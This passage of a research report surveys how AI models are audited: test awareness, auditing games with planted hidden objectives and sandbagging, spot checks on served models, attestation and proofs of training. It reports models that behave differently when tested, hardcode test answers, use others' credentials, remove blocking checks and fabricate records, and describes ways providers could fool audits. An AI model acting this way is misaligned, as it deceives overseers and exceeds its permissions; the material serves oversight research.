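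Apollo argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with models' awareness of being tested. A model's written reasoning reveals only some of this awareness. When Anthropic examined the internals of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Without comparable access, an outsider would have to take the developer's word for such results.

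Apollo asks for access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the model's activations. It also wants outsiders to be able to use any tools a developer has for suppressing test awareness. It says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This assumption is a sensible precaution, but as a description it goes further than the evidence, since models do not always change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

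White-box access reduces this limit but does not remove it. Suppressing one internal signal might leave others in place, or change the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Records of real use avoid much of the difficulty, but they become available only after someone has started using the model. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has made a stronger claim, writing that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

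### Looking inside the model

An auditor who cannot rely on a model's behaviour in tests might look for a flaw in the model itself. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which examined this approach through an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it, and also trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

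*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective in the exercise that Goyal and colleagues cited, where access to the weights and training data appeared to make the difference. The exercise is among the best evidence for deep access, but it involved only one model and four teams. It also doesn't show whether the weights or the data helped more, which matters to developers willing to share only one of them.

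Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger version of the game. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, using several training methods. This produced 56 models, none of which readily admitted to its behaviour. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

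| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus asking the model to continue raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the model's reply begins, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
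| Chat, plus summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools needed more than a normal chat window but did not need access to the model's internals. A developer who offered only chat would therefore still limit the auditor. Tools for reading or changing internals raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the auditor slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

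Part of the problem was that the auditing agent did not always understand what it had found. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool for reading the model's internals highlighted features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, the tool's clues were enough. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the tool, and in 1 of 16 with chat alone.

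A more capable auditor, human or artificial, might follow up such clues better. But the success rates are also inflated in one respect, because the agent was instructed to find a planted behaviour and never had to decide whether a model had one. Taylor and colleagues' auditors did have to decide, and most of their mistakes were false positives. Their probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also flagged models that were not sandbagging. Probes can also miss lies. Goyal and colleagues' probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training examples.

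Researchers plant flaws so they can count how many an auditor misses, which they can't do with natural flaws because nobody has a complete list of them. If a tool misses a planted flaw, there is good reason to doubt that it will reliably find natural flaws of the same kind. Finding a planted flaw is weaker evidence that the tool will find natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the brief, narrow training used to plant a flaw tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model, while a flaw that develops over a whole training run may be more spread out and harder to see.

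Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that began to underperform on purpose without such training might reveal its plan in its chain of thought. We therefore can't estimate an audit tool's success rate on natural flaws from its success rate on planted ones, because nobody knows whether to adjust the figure up or down, or by how much.

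Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can contain backdoors that no feasible inspection would find, even with better tools. To rule them out, auditors would need evidence about how the developer trained the model, and even an accurate record of the training run could fail to reveal a backdoor if someone had poisoned the training data.

### What audits establish well

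Tests are much better at showing that a fault exists. One reproducible failure is enough, however small the sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial audits, fixed tests and monitoring as the company's three ways of checking models. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which get large amounts of computing power to search for faults, caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks. Other models removed checks that blocked their progress, or fabricated records without telling the user. OpenAI can start fixing these faults without knowing how often they occur.

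The failure has to be reproducible. In Taylor and colleagues' game, suspicious transcripts from innocent models led the auditors to the wrong answer. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison suggests that a failure in an artificial test may also depend on the test. An auditor should therefore look for the same behaviour in records of real use before saying how much it matters.

Audits can also show that a specific claim is false. If a developer says its model refuses every request for help evading DNA screening, one helpful answer refutes the claim, as one matching file would if the developer said that none of the test questions were in the training data. An auditor can do very little with a claim that a model is "safe" or "aligned", because no single result would contradict it. Developers who want credit for passing an audit should therefore have to state their claims precisely before it begins.

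Evidence can also support some positive claims, if they are modest enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test, but that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not cheat on tasks in order to pursue some long-term goal. An auditor could likewise support a developer's claim that its model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, at 95% confidence, by running about 30,000 trials drawn at random from real use without a failure.

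## Checking that the model in use is the model that was audited

An audit examines one set of weights, but the provider of a closed model can change the service at any time, usually without its customers noticing. Even an excellent audit can therefore describe a model that nobody is using. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that customers of closed models have to trust the developer to serve the advertised model and not to change its behaviour in later updates.

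### How the two come apart

Developers often keep training a model after auditors have tested it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio's first tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were on a variant that OpenAI later replaced with a stricter one. If OpenAI had loosened the model again a week after SecureBio's final report, readers of the report could not have known.

A released model can perform very differently from the version that was tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released ranked much lower.

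Providers also have financial reasons to switch models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. A provider can also route some requests to a smaller or older model. It may do so innocently, for instance because the right model is overloaded, but customers still don't get what they paid for. A provider can leave the weights unchanged but rewrite the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, or loosen the filters. Developers also run some versions only inside the company, where customers cannot check them.

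### Comparing the answers

Someone with a trustworthy copy of the audited model can put the same prompts to the copy and to the service. Matching the answers one by one doesn't work, because models choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole batches instead. Their measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. They then calculate:

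distance = (average similarity among the copy's answers) + (average similarity among the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the copy's answers and the service's)

Suppose two answers from the copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the copy and one from the service also match at 20, the distance is 0. If they match at only 17, the distance is 6. Some distance arises by chance, so Gao and colleagues repeat the calculation 1,000 times with two batches from the copy, and flag a service only if its distance is unusually large compared with those 1,000 results.

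In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting 16-bit copies of 32-bit models, the mildest compression in the experiment. It did better on later checkpoints. It detected one round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia.

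Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from the real Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. This is good evidence that the model in use often isn't quite the advertised one, but it does not show deceit, since a wrong setting or a software bug could have the same effect. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the research before publication.)

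A dishonest provider can make the test far less useful. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when a provider sent only 20% of requests to a compressed copy. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Simpler checks fared worse. Programs trained to tell a compressed model's text from the original's were right about half the time, and asking a model for its name fails if the provider has scripted the answer.

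*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial substitution, in which a different model answers only some of the requests. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a copy of the claimed model to calculate how improbable each answer is. A setting such as greater randomness shifts the improbability of the whole batch, so the auditor corrects for that shift and counts the answers that are still very improbable. A few such answers are normal, but a large number suggests that another model wrote some of them.

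TokenRhythm's method wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, for less than $0.16 in charges from the service. In the main short-answer trials, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) caught any substitution. TokenRhythm adapted both rival tests itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

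With ordinary user settings, API-TAIL never detected when the previous release of a Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, answered 10% of requests. Doubling the number of prompts didn't help. API-TAIL also counts services that run at 8-bit precision as honest. That may suit a customer who wants a fair price, but an auditor who tested the uncompressed weights has not shown that the 8-bit version is equally safe.

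Other methods also have trouble detecting small changes. *DiFR* (2025) reliably detected 4-bit compression across different kinds of hardware, but sometimes missed a slightly wrong randomness setting. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers, and identifies agents by which tools they choose. It distinguished the models in all 630 pairs tested.

Closed models are harder to check, because only the developer has a copy to compare with. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests whether services that claim to offer Claude, GPT and other models match a reference configuration. If the reference is the developer's own service, such a test can expose a dishonest reseller, but not a developer that has changed the model for everyone.

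An auditor could check for changes by saving a batch of answers during the audit and repeating the prompts every month. The prompts would have to stay secret, and the saved answers would have to come from the version meant for release, since a helpful-only version would answer differently even if nothing had changed. Some services also reveal the probabilities behind their answers, which makes monitoring much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that could detect a single step of fine-tuning from requests for one token each, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But a test this sensitive will also flag harmless updates, and somebody then has to find out whether the change matters. Providers can also stop publishing the probabilities.

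### Hashes and attestation

Hardware checks identify the weights directly by their hash instead of relying on statistics. No one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so an auditor could include the hash in the report to identify the audited weights without revealing them. But a provider could copy that hash onto its website while running different weights.

Attestation is meant to prevent this. When a program starts in a trusted execution environment, the processor computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. A user can check the signature with information from the chip's maker. If the program is public, the user can work out what its hash should be. A public program can report the hash of secret weights, and the user can believe the report because anyone can inspect the program's code.

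Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, combines these tools so that a user can confirm a test result without seeing the weights:

1. The auditor publishes a program that runs the test, along with its settings.
2. The developer loads the secret weights into a trusted execution environment that runs this program.
3. The program computes the hash of the weights, runs the test and records the score.
4. The processor signs a certificate that ties together the program, its settings, the hash of the weights and the score.
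5. The developer loads the weights onto a serving machine, inside another trusted execution environment. Open-source software there computes the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the processor signs the result.
6. The user's software checks both signatures, confirms that both programs match their published code, and compares the two hashes of the weights. If the hashes match, the serving machine holds the weights that earned the score.

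For language models, this is still only a design. Imamura, who works for the confidential-computing company Acompany, built a prototype that ran a security scanner on Python code, but gives no figures for speed or cost. The design also lets a developer run many tests and show only the certificates with favorable results, so Imamura advises users to specify which tests they require. Even if the model's weights match those that were audited, its instructions or filters may differ. A developer could add hashes of those files to the certificate, but users would have to insist on it.

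*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports three benchmarks run on a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights, inside a sealed part of an Amazon server. In this design, the hardware signs a statement with every answer, linking the answer to the prompt, the weights and the audit result, so a provider could not show one machine's certificate and answer from another.

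It also accounts for compression, which changes the hash even when harmless. The sealed machine compresses the weights itself and signs a statement that links the old hash to the new one. Users then know that the compressed model came from the original, though not that it behaves the same way. In the experiment, the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process.

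### AFTUNE

Many companies pay a provider to fine-tune a model on their data and then run it for them. They have to trust the provider to do all the training they paid for and to serve the resulting model. Large models are often too big for one trusted execution environment, and fine-tuning takes even more memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTUNE, a system that lets the provider work on ordinary processors and checks samples of the work afterwards.

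The provider publishes the hash of the base model before any contract. During fine-tuning, it divides the work into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers and a few training steps. It stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. A trusted execution environment at the provider then repeats the calculations in those blocks and compares the results. The output of one block is the input of the next, so the provider can't insert false numbers between blocks without creating a mismatch somewhere.

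If the provider has tampered with k blocks and the customer checks a share π of all blocks at random, the chance of catching the tampering is about 1 − (1 − π)^k. With 100 bad blocks among 1,000, checking 1% gives a chance of about 65%. In calculations for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, checking 5% of blocks gave a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. Small changes are much harder to catch. If the provider altered 10% of the weights at a single step, checking half the blocks could still give no more than a 50% chance of catching it.

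Customers can improve their chances of catching a problem by choosing which blocks to check based on the threat. To look for planted training data, they can check only the blocks where data enters. In the example claim, this could let a company confirm with high probability that the provider had not added test questions to the fine-tuning data. The company would learn nothing about the base model's training, which requires other methods, such as attested training and zero-knowledge proofs of training. An audit of the base model also would not carry over to the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

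AFTUNE can also check individual answers by repeating part of the calculation that produced them. Different processors round numbers differently, so the check has to tolerate small errors. Jin and colleagues found that with a common 16-bit format, a provider could hide a harmful change within that tolerance. They recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking answers, which takes twice the memory per number.

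### What the checks cost

| Source | What the researchers measured | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Price per token, sealed and unsealed, without a graphics processor | 2.2 times the price |
| Cai and colleagues | Output of a sealed Nvidia H100 graphics processor | Under 3% lower with 64 simultaneous requests; 15% lower with one |
| Jin and colleagues | Fine-tuning time for models with 8 and 14 billion weights | 11% to 36% longer |
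| Jin and colleagues | Time to answer a request, same models | 4% to 15% longer |

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an unsealed graphics processor. Most of that gap came from using ordinary processors, and Cai and colleagues' result suggests that newer hardware can remove it. The AFTUNE figures exclude the checks themselves, which took 21 to 122 seconds per fine-tuning block, and the storage, which was 131 to 304 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. AFTUNE's default was also the 16-bit format, so secure checks of answers would probably cost more than the table suggests. All these models are far smaller than the leading closed ones, which run across many processors.

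This overhead is still low enough that it is a weak reason, on its own, to refuse hardware checks. By comparison, Jin and colleagues cite a zero-knowledge proof system that added as much as 15 minutes to producing a single token.

### Whom users still have to trust

Every hardware check depends on the chip maker's signature, which is worthless if someone else can forge it. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys from current chips by tapping the connection to the memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attacker needs physical access to the machine. A developer that runs its own data centre has that access, and may have a motive to forge a good result.

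Imamura therefore wants a neutral party to host the machines, and suggests cloud companies. They guard their buildings well, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI developers, so they may not be neutral. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several makers, so that users can choose which one to trust. But the weights would then be exposed if any one chip failed.

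Users also depend on whoever wrote the test. Attestation can prove that a particular program produced a score of 95%, but not that the test was a good one. With statistical checks, the author decides which differences count as legitimate, as TokenRhythm did with 8-bit models. Few users will read the code or check a signature themselves, so they will also rely on the people who write the software that does it for them.

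Some of the technology needed for this check is already commercially available. Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines with trusted execution environments, and Nvidia sells graphics processors that support them. Apple lets outsiders inspect the software behind Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. Tinfoil, a start-up, launched a service in 2025 that runs open-weight models in trusted execution environments and lets customers verify the software. These companies mainly promise privacy. Customers who know which software is running still need an audit of the model.

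Zingg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that users of closed models could rely only on black-box checks. Developers could improve on this cheaply by giving auditors the hash of the weights they test and keeping a copy of every version they release. Customers would still have to take the developer's word for which version they were using, but a regulator or court could later check whether the developer had told the truth.

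## Proving how a model was trained

A matching hash shows that a service runs the audited weights, but not where those weights came from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's parameters do not link back to its training data by default. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that even if a developer publishes the weights, data and code together, outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the weights came from that data and code.

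The completeness problem therefore applies even to fully open models. If a search of the published files finds no test questions, the developer may still have trained on them in a file it left out of the release.

A regulator faces the same problem. Zingg and colleagues warn that an inspector who cannot connect the data to the weights may spend part of the audit on material the developer never used. Official approval would then inspire more trust than the audit justified.

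### Why retraining does not settle the question

The obvious way to check how a model was trained is to rerun the published code on the published data and see whether it produces the same weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, calls this unworkable, partly because each check would take as much computing power as the original run.

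Someone who could afford to retrain a model would still end up with different weights, because computers round numbers in a way that can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, and they round after nearly every operation. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, 100 + 0.4 makes 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

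Training involves an enormous number of such sums. A graphics processor splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the results in an order that depends on the hardware. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences carry forward. The second run therefore ends with slightly different weights and a completely different hash. An outsider who sees the mismatch cannot tell whether rounding or a hidden file caused it, so a dishonest developer can always blame rounding.

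### The comparison with open-source software

People often defend open models by analogy with open-source software, where many independent reviewers can find faults. Zingg and colleagues think the analogy fails in several places. An outsider can cheaply rebuild a program from its published code in a controlled setting and compare the result with the original bit by bit. Reviewers can also read the code, because programmers write it for people to read. Nobody can read a frontier model's training data in any depth, and the weights have no clear connection to what the model does.

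Faults in a model are also harder to repair than security holes in ordinary software, which a programmer can usually fix by changing a few lines. Fine-tuning a faulty model often fails to remove the fault and sometimes only makes it harder to detect. The reliable remedy is to train the model again from scratch, which is expensive.

The people at risk are also different. A company has a reason to install a software patch because the patch protects the company itself. A criminal who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack has no reason to install a safer version, and the victims may never have used the model.

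This comparison makes open software look slightly better than it is. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their security flaws, and some serious holes in open code went unnoticed for years. But a software company that publishes one program and ships another runs a real risk that someone will rebuild the published code and notice the difference. The developer of a large open model runs much less risk of being caught, which weakens the idea that publication alone keeps developers honest.

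### What openness costs and what it buys

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone remove its safeguards, and publishing its training data and filtering methods can help attackers further. Models are easier to jailbreak in languages that were rare in their training data, and an attacker with the data can identify those languages. Someone who knows how a developer filters its data can write harmful documents that pass the filter.

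Developers also cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testing found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because it is an open-weight model, with more than 3 million downloads a month.

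The legal risks come mainly from the data. Authors and publishers can search an open dataset for their own work, and a match proves that the developer used it. A closed developer may have used the same material, but this is harder to prove. According to Zingg and colleagues, legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less of their data, and some now release only most of it. A partial release is much less useful for an audit, because the missing part could easily contain a benchmark of a few thousand questions. Other developers publish lists of web addresses, but the pages at those addresses can change after the training run.

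The case for openness is still strong. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier, and they think a good future with AI will need both open and closed models. Zingg and colleagues list other benefits. Users who download a model can adapt it, and nobody can take it away, whereas in 2026 American export controls temporarily cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. People who run a model themselves also know that the model they test is the one they use. Reviewers can examine the code around a model much as they would any other software, and researchers have found models on Hugging Face that came with malicious code.

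Openness is also very effective at exposing honest mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues found test questions in Olmo 3's published files without needing proof that the files were complete. Completeness matters only when a search for test questions finds none. Zingg and colleagues are right that openness cannot stop a determined liar, but the developers in this report's examples were more often careless than dishonest.

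### Recording the run and replaying parts of it

Researchers have proposed several ways to prove which data produced a model's weights without repeating the whole training run, but developers have barely adopted them. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, and none of the reports mentioned any technique for establishing where a model came from.

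| Method | What the trainer records | What the verifier does | Largest model shown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Checkpoints, settings and the order of the data | Replays some segments and allows for rounding | Small image classifiers | False data can produce nearly the same weights |
| Proof-of-training-data | The same, plus a random seed fixed in advance | Also tests whether checkpoints remember the declared data | Small language models | The verifier cannot test for data it does not know about |
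| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes of the data and weights, with a mathematical proof | Checks the proof without seeing the data | An image classifier with 10 million weights | The proof takes far too long to produce |
| Attested training | Signed hashes of the code, data and weights | Checks the signature and compares the hashes | Small models, and fine-tuning | Everyone has to trust the chip and its maker |
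| Bitwise reproducible training | Checkpoints and a hash of every step | Replays steps and expects an exact match | A language model with 1.61 billion weights | Training is at least five times slower |

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, introduced the first method. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data items used in each step and a hash of those items. The verifier picks some segments of the run, repeats the training steps from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

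Because of rounding, the two will rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts a small difference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the formal condition. A log is valid if, at every recorded step i,

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ is the weights at step i, xᵢ is the data used, g is the training rule, d is a measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the largest difference the verifier will accept. A trainer who starts from an existing model must also supply a proof for that model, because otherwise the forbidden training could have happened before the first checkpoint.

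Replaying only some segments saves computing power and protects secrets. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) notes that the trainer needs to reveal only the data from the chosen segments and can give hashes for the rest.

Storage is the main burden on the trainer. The total is the number of checkpoints multiplied by the size of each. Gensyn's small model, Open-1B, trained for 80,957 steps with a checkpoint every 100, or about 810 in total. Each weight takes 2 bytes, and the training software keeps two running averages per weight at 4 bytes each. A checkpoint is therefore about 16 gigabytes, and the full set about 13 terabytes. A model with a trillion weights would need about 8 petabytes on the same schedule.

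*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking training runs in scientific research, reduces storage by letting the trainer delete most checkpoints during the run. After each epoch, or full pass through the data, the trainer combines the hashes of that epoch's checkpoints into a single hash and posts it on a public ledger. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier will replay, so the trainer cannot know in advance which parts of the run will be checked. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. Training for a language model may end before one epoch is complete (Open-1B got through 89% of one), so the developer would have to post hashes much more often to save any space.

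The method's weak point is its tolerance for rounding. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) observes that a distance measure reduces a huge set of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints may pass. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes a more worrying possibility called forgeability, in which a trainer replaces some data with other data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. A developer could in principle train on the test questions and then submit a log that falsely attributes the checkpoints to harmless text. Zingg and colleagues cite later research on such attacks and conclude that proof-of-learning is too fragile to rely on.

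*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, which tries to make forgery harder. The trainer commits to the random seed before training, and so has less freedom to pick convenient values afterwards. The verifier also tests checkpoints against the training log. A model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, so if a checkpoint doesn't do this for text that the log lists as recent, the log is probably false.

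This works well against false entries but poorly against omissions, because the verifier cannot test a passage it has never seen. The example claim is an exception because the verifier already has the test questions and could check whether any checkpoint predicts them suspiciously well. But the effect fades as training continues, so the verifier could miss it if the checkpoints are too far apart.

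### How many steps to replay

Suppose a developer altered a share f of the training steps, and the verifier replays k steps chosen at random. If replaying an altered step always reveals the alteration, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the developer altered 1% of the steps, a verifier who replays 300 steps has a 95% chance of catching the change. As with AFTUNE's spot checks, small changes are much harder to catch. If only 10 steps in a run of 100,000 were altered, replaying 1,000 steps gives a chance of only about 10%. The verifier would need to replay about 30,000 steps, nearly a third of the run, to reach 95%.

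A cheat can reduce the chance of being caught further by putting all the altered steps in one segment, because verifiers have to start from a checkpoint and so usually replay whole segments. For example, the 100,000 steps might form 1,000 segments of 100 steps, of which the verifier replays 10, again making 1,000 steps. The chance of catching at least one of the 10 altered steps is still about 10% if they are in 10 different segments, but falls to 1% if they are all in the same segment.

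A very small number of documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model, so checks that cover only part of a training run are inadequate.

Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to make it harder to plant poisoned documents in training data. The developer would publish a hash of a large pool of data, and a public source of random numbers would then determine which items to use and in what order. Someone trying to get a poisoned document selected would have to put more of them into the pool, which would give reviewers a better chance of noticing. Outsiders would still need to confirm that the developer trained on the selected items.

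### Proofs that reveal nothing else

In theory, zero-knowledge proofs would suit closed models best. The trainer publishes hashes of the data and the weights, together with a mathematical proof that a stated training process produced those weights from that data. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the data or the weights. A developer could use the same technique to prove, without an on-site audit, that none of its training items matched a published list of test questions.

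The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that their system took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking the finished proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B's run would take more than two years, even for this classifier, which is less than 1% of Open-1B's size. Casper and colleagues call such proofs "currently computationally prohibitive" for runs with billions of weights and trillions of data points.

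Even with faster methods, the parties would still have to state exactly what they want to prove, which can be difficult. For example, a reworded test question is much harder to define in a form that a proof can cover than a word-for-word copy. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about advanced safety training, which often involves judgements that are hard to express mathematically. They expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if the proofs become more efficient.

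### Training inside sealed hardware

In attested training, the developer runs the training code inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs a statement of which code ran. The code records hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. A verifier who has the same files can compute their hashes and compare. Because the signed statement describes the original run, the verifier does not have to repeat the training, and the rounding differences a repeat could introduce do not matter.

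Zingg and colleagues consider this mainly a benefit for open models, since the public cannot compare hashes with files it does not have. I think audits are an important exception, because an auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could check that the files the developer handed over were the ones used in the training run. This would largely solve the completeness problem for training data. If the developer had secretly trained the model for another week, the hash of the weights would no longer match the certificate.

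The certificate has to cover the model's whole history, from its first random weights to the version on sale. So far, researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning. Newer graphics processors support sealed computing, and Zingg and colleagues think the hardware may soon no longer be the limit. Training a frontier model would still require a very large number of chips to work together without leaving a gap in the record. As with other hardware checks, users would have to trust the chip and its maker.

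Aguirre and Millet used a simpler component in their fine-tuning tool: the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that most servers already have. When a server starts, the chip records hashes of the server's basic software, so any later change to that software can be detected. It then ties the training code and data to the finished weights. The tool worked only with data publicly available online, which rules out most commercial training.

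Their paper goes too far in suggesting that a verifier could use the tool to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, since the same paper acknowledges that the project had not yet dealt with detecting poisoned data.

### OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues instead removed the rounding differences. They distinguish determinism, where a computation gives the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, where it gives the same result on different kinds of machine. Standard training software can offer determinism, but an audit needs reproducibility because auditors do not own the developer's cluster.

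Gensyn therefore wrote RepOps, a library of mathematical operations that always adds numbers in the same order, whether it runs on an ordinary processor or on an Nvidia or Apple graphics processor. Some machines multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other machine do the same. It computes each random number from a fixed seed and the number's position in a list, so the result does not depend on how the machine divides the work.

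The order of the data also has to stay the same. Most training software changes the order when the number of processors changes. For Open-1B, the seed and the list of sources define one long stream of text, which the software cuts into windows of 4,097 tokens. The number of processors affects only which processor loads which window.

The 48 processors in Gensyn's cluster each worked on part of every step and then added up their results in an order that Gensyn had also fixed. An auditor's computer can do each processor's work in turn, add the results in the same order and get exactly the same weights. Gensyn published a hash for every step, covering the data, the weights and the other numbers that the training software keeps. If a single bit differs, the hashes will not match, so the check has no margin of error for a forger to exploit.

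Engineering problems interrupted the training run, which took seven segments to finish. After each restart, the team repeated some steps from an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes with those from the first attempt. These checks are useful evidence that the system works, although the developer was checking its own run on its own cluster.

One person could not realistically replay the whole run, because training took 27.8 days on 48 processors, or more than three and a half years on one. Donaghy and colleagues instead propose shared verification, in which many volunteers each certify some steps until together they have covered the run. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking a step in between requires replaying the steps since the previous checkpoint. Based on the cluster's figures, one of Gensyn's processors would take roughly 40 hours to replay a full 100-step segment,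 and a home computer would take much longer.

Shared verification avoids the sampling problem only if the volunteers cover every step. It also brings back a little of the trust that the system was meant to remove, because a dishonest developer could pose as dozens of volunteers and certify the steps it had altered. Anyone who doubts a certificate can check it by replaying the segment it covers, which is much less work than repeating the whole run.

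All of this made training far slower. Donaghy and colleagues compared their system with PyTorch, the standard training software, on the same model and data.

| Set-up | Tokens per second on six machines | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | None |
| RepOps, 8-bit, without hashes | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, 8-bit, with a hash of every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| RepOps, 16-bit, without hashes | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

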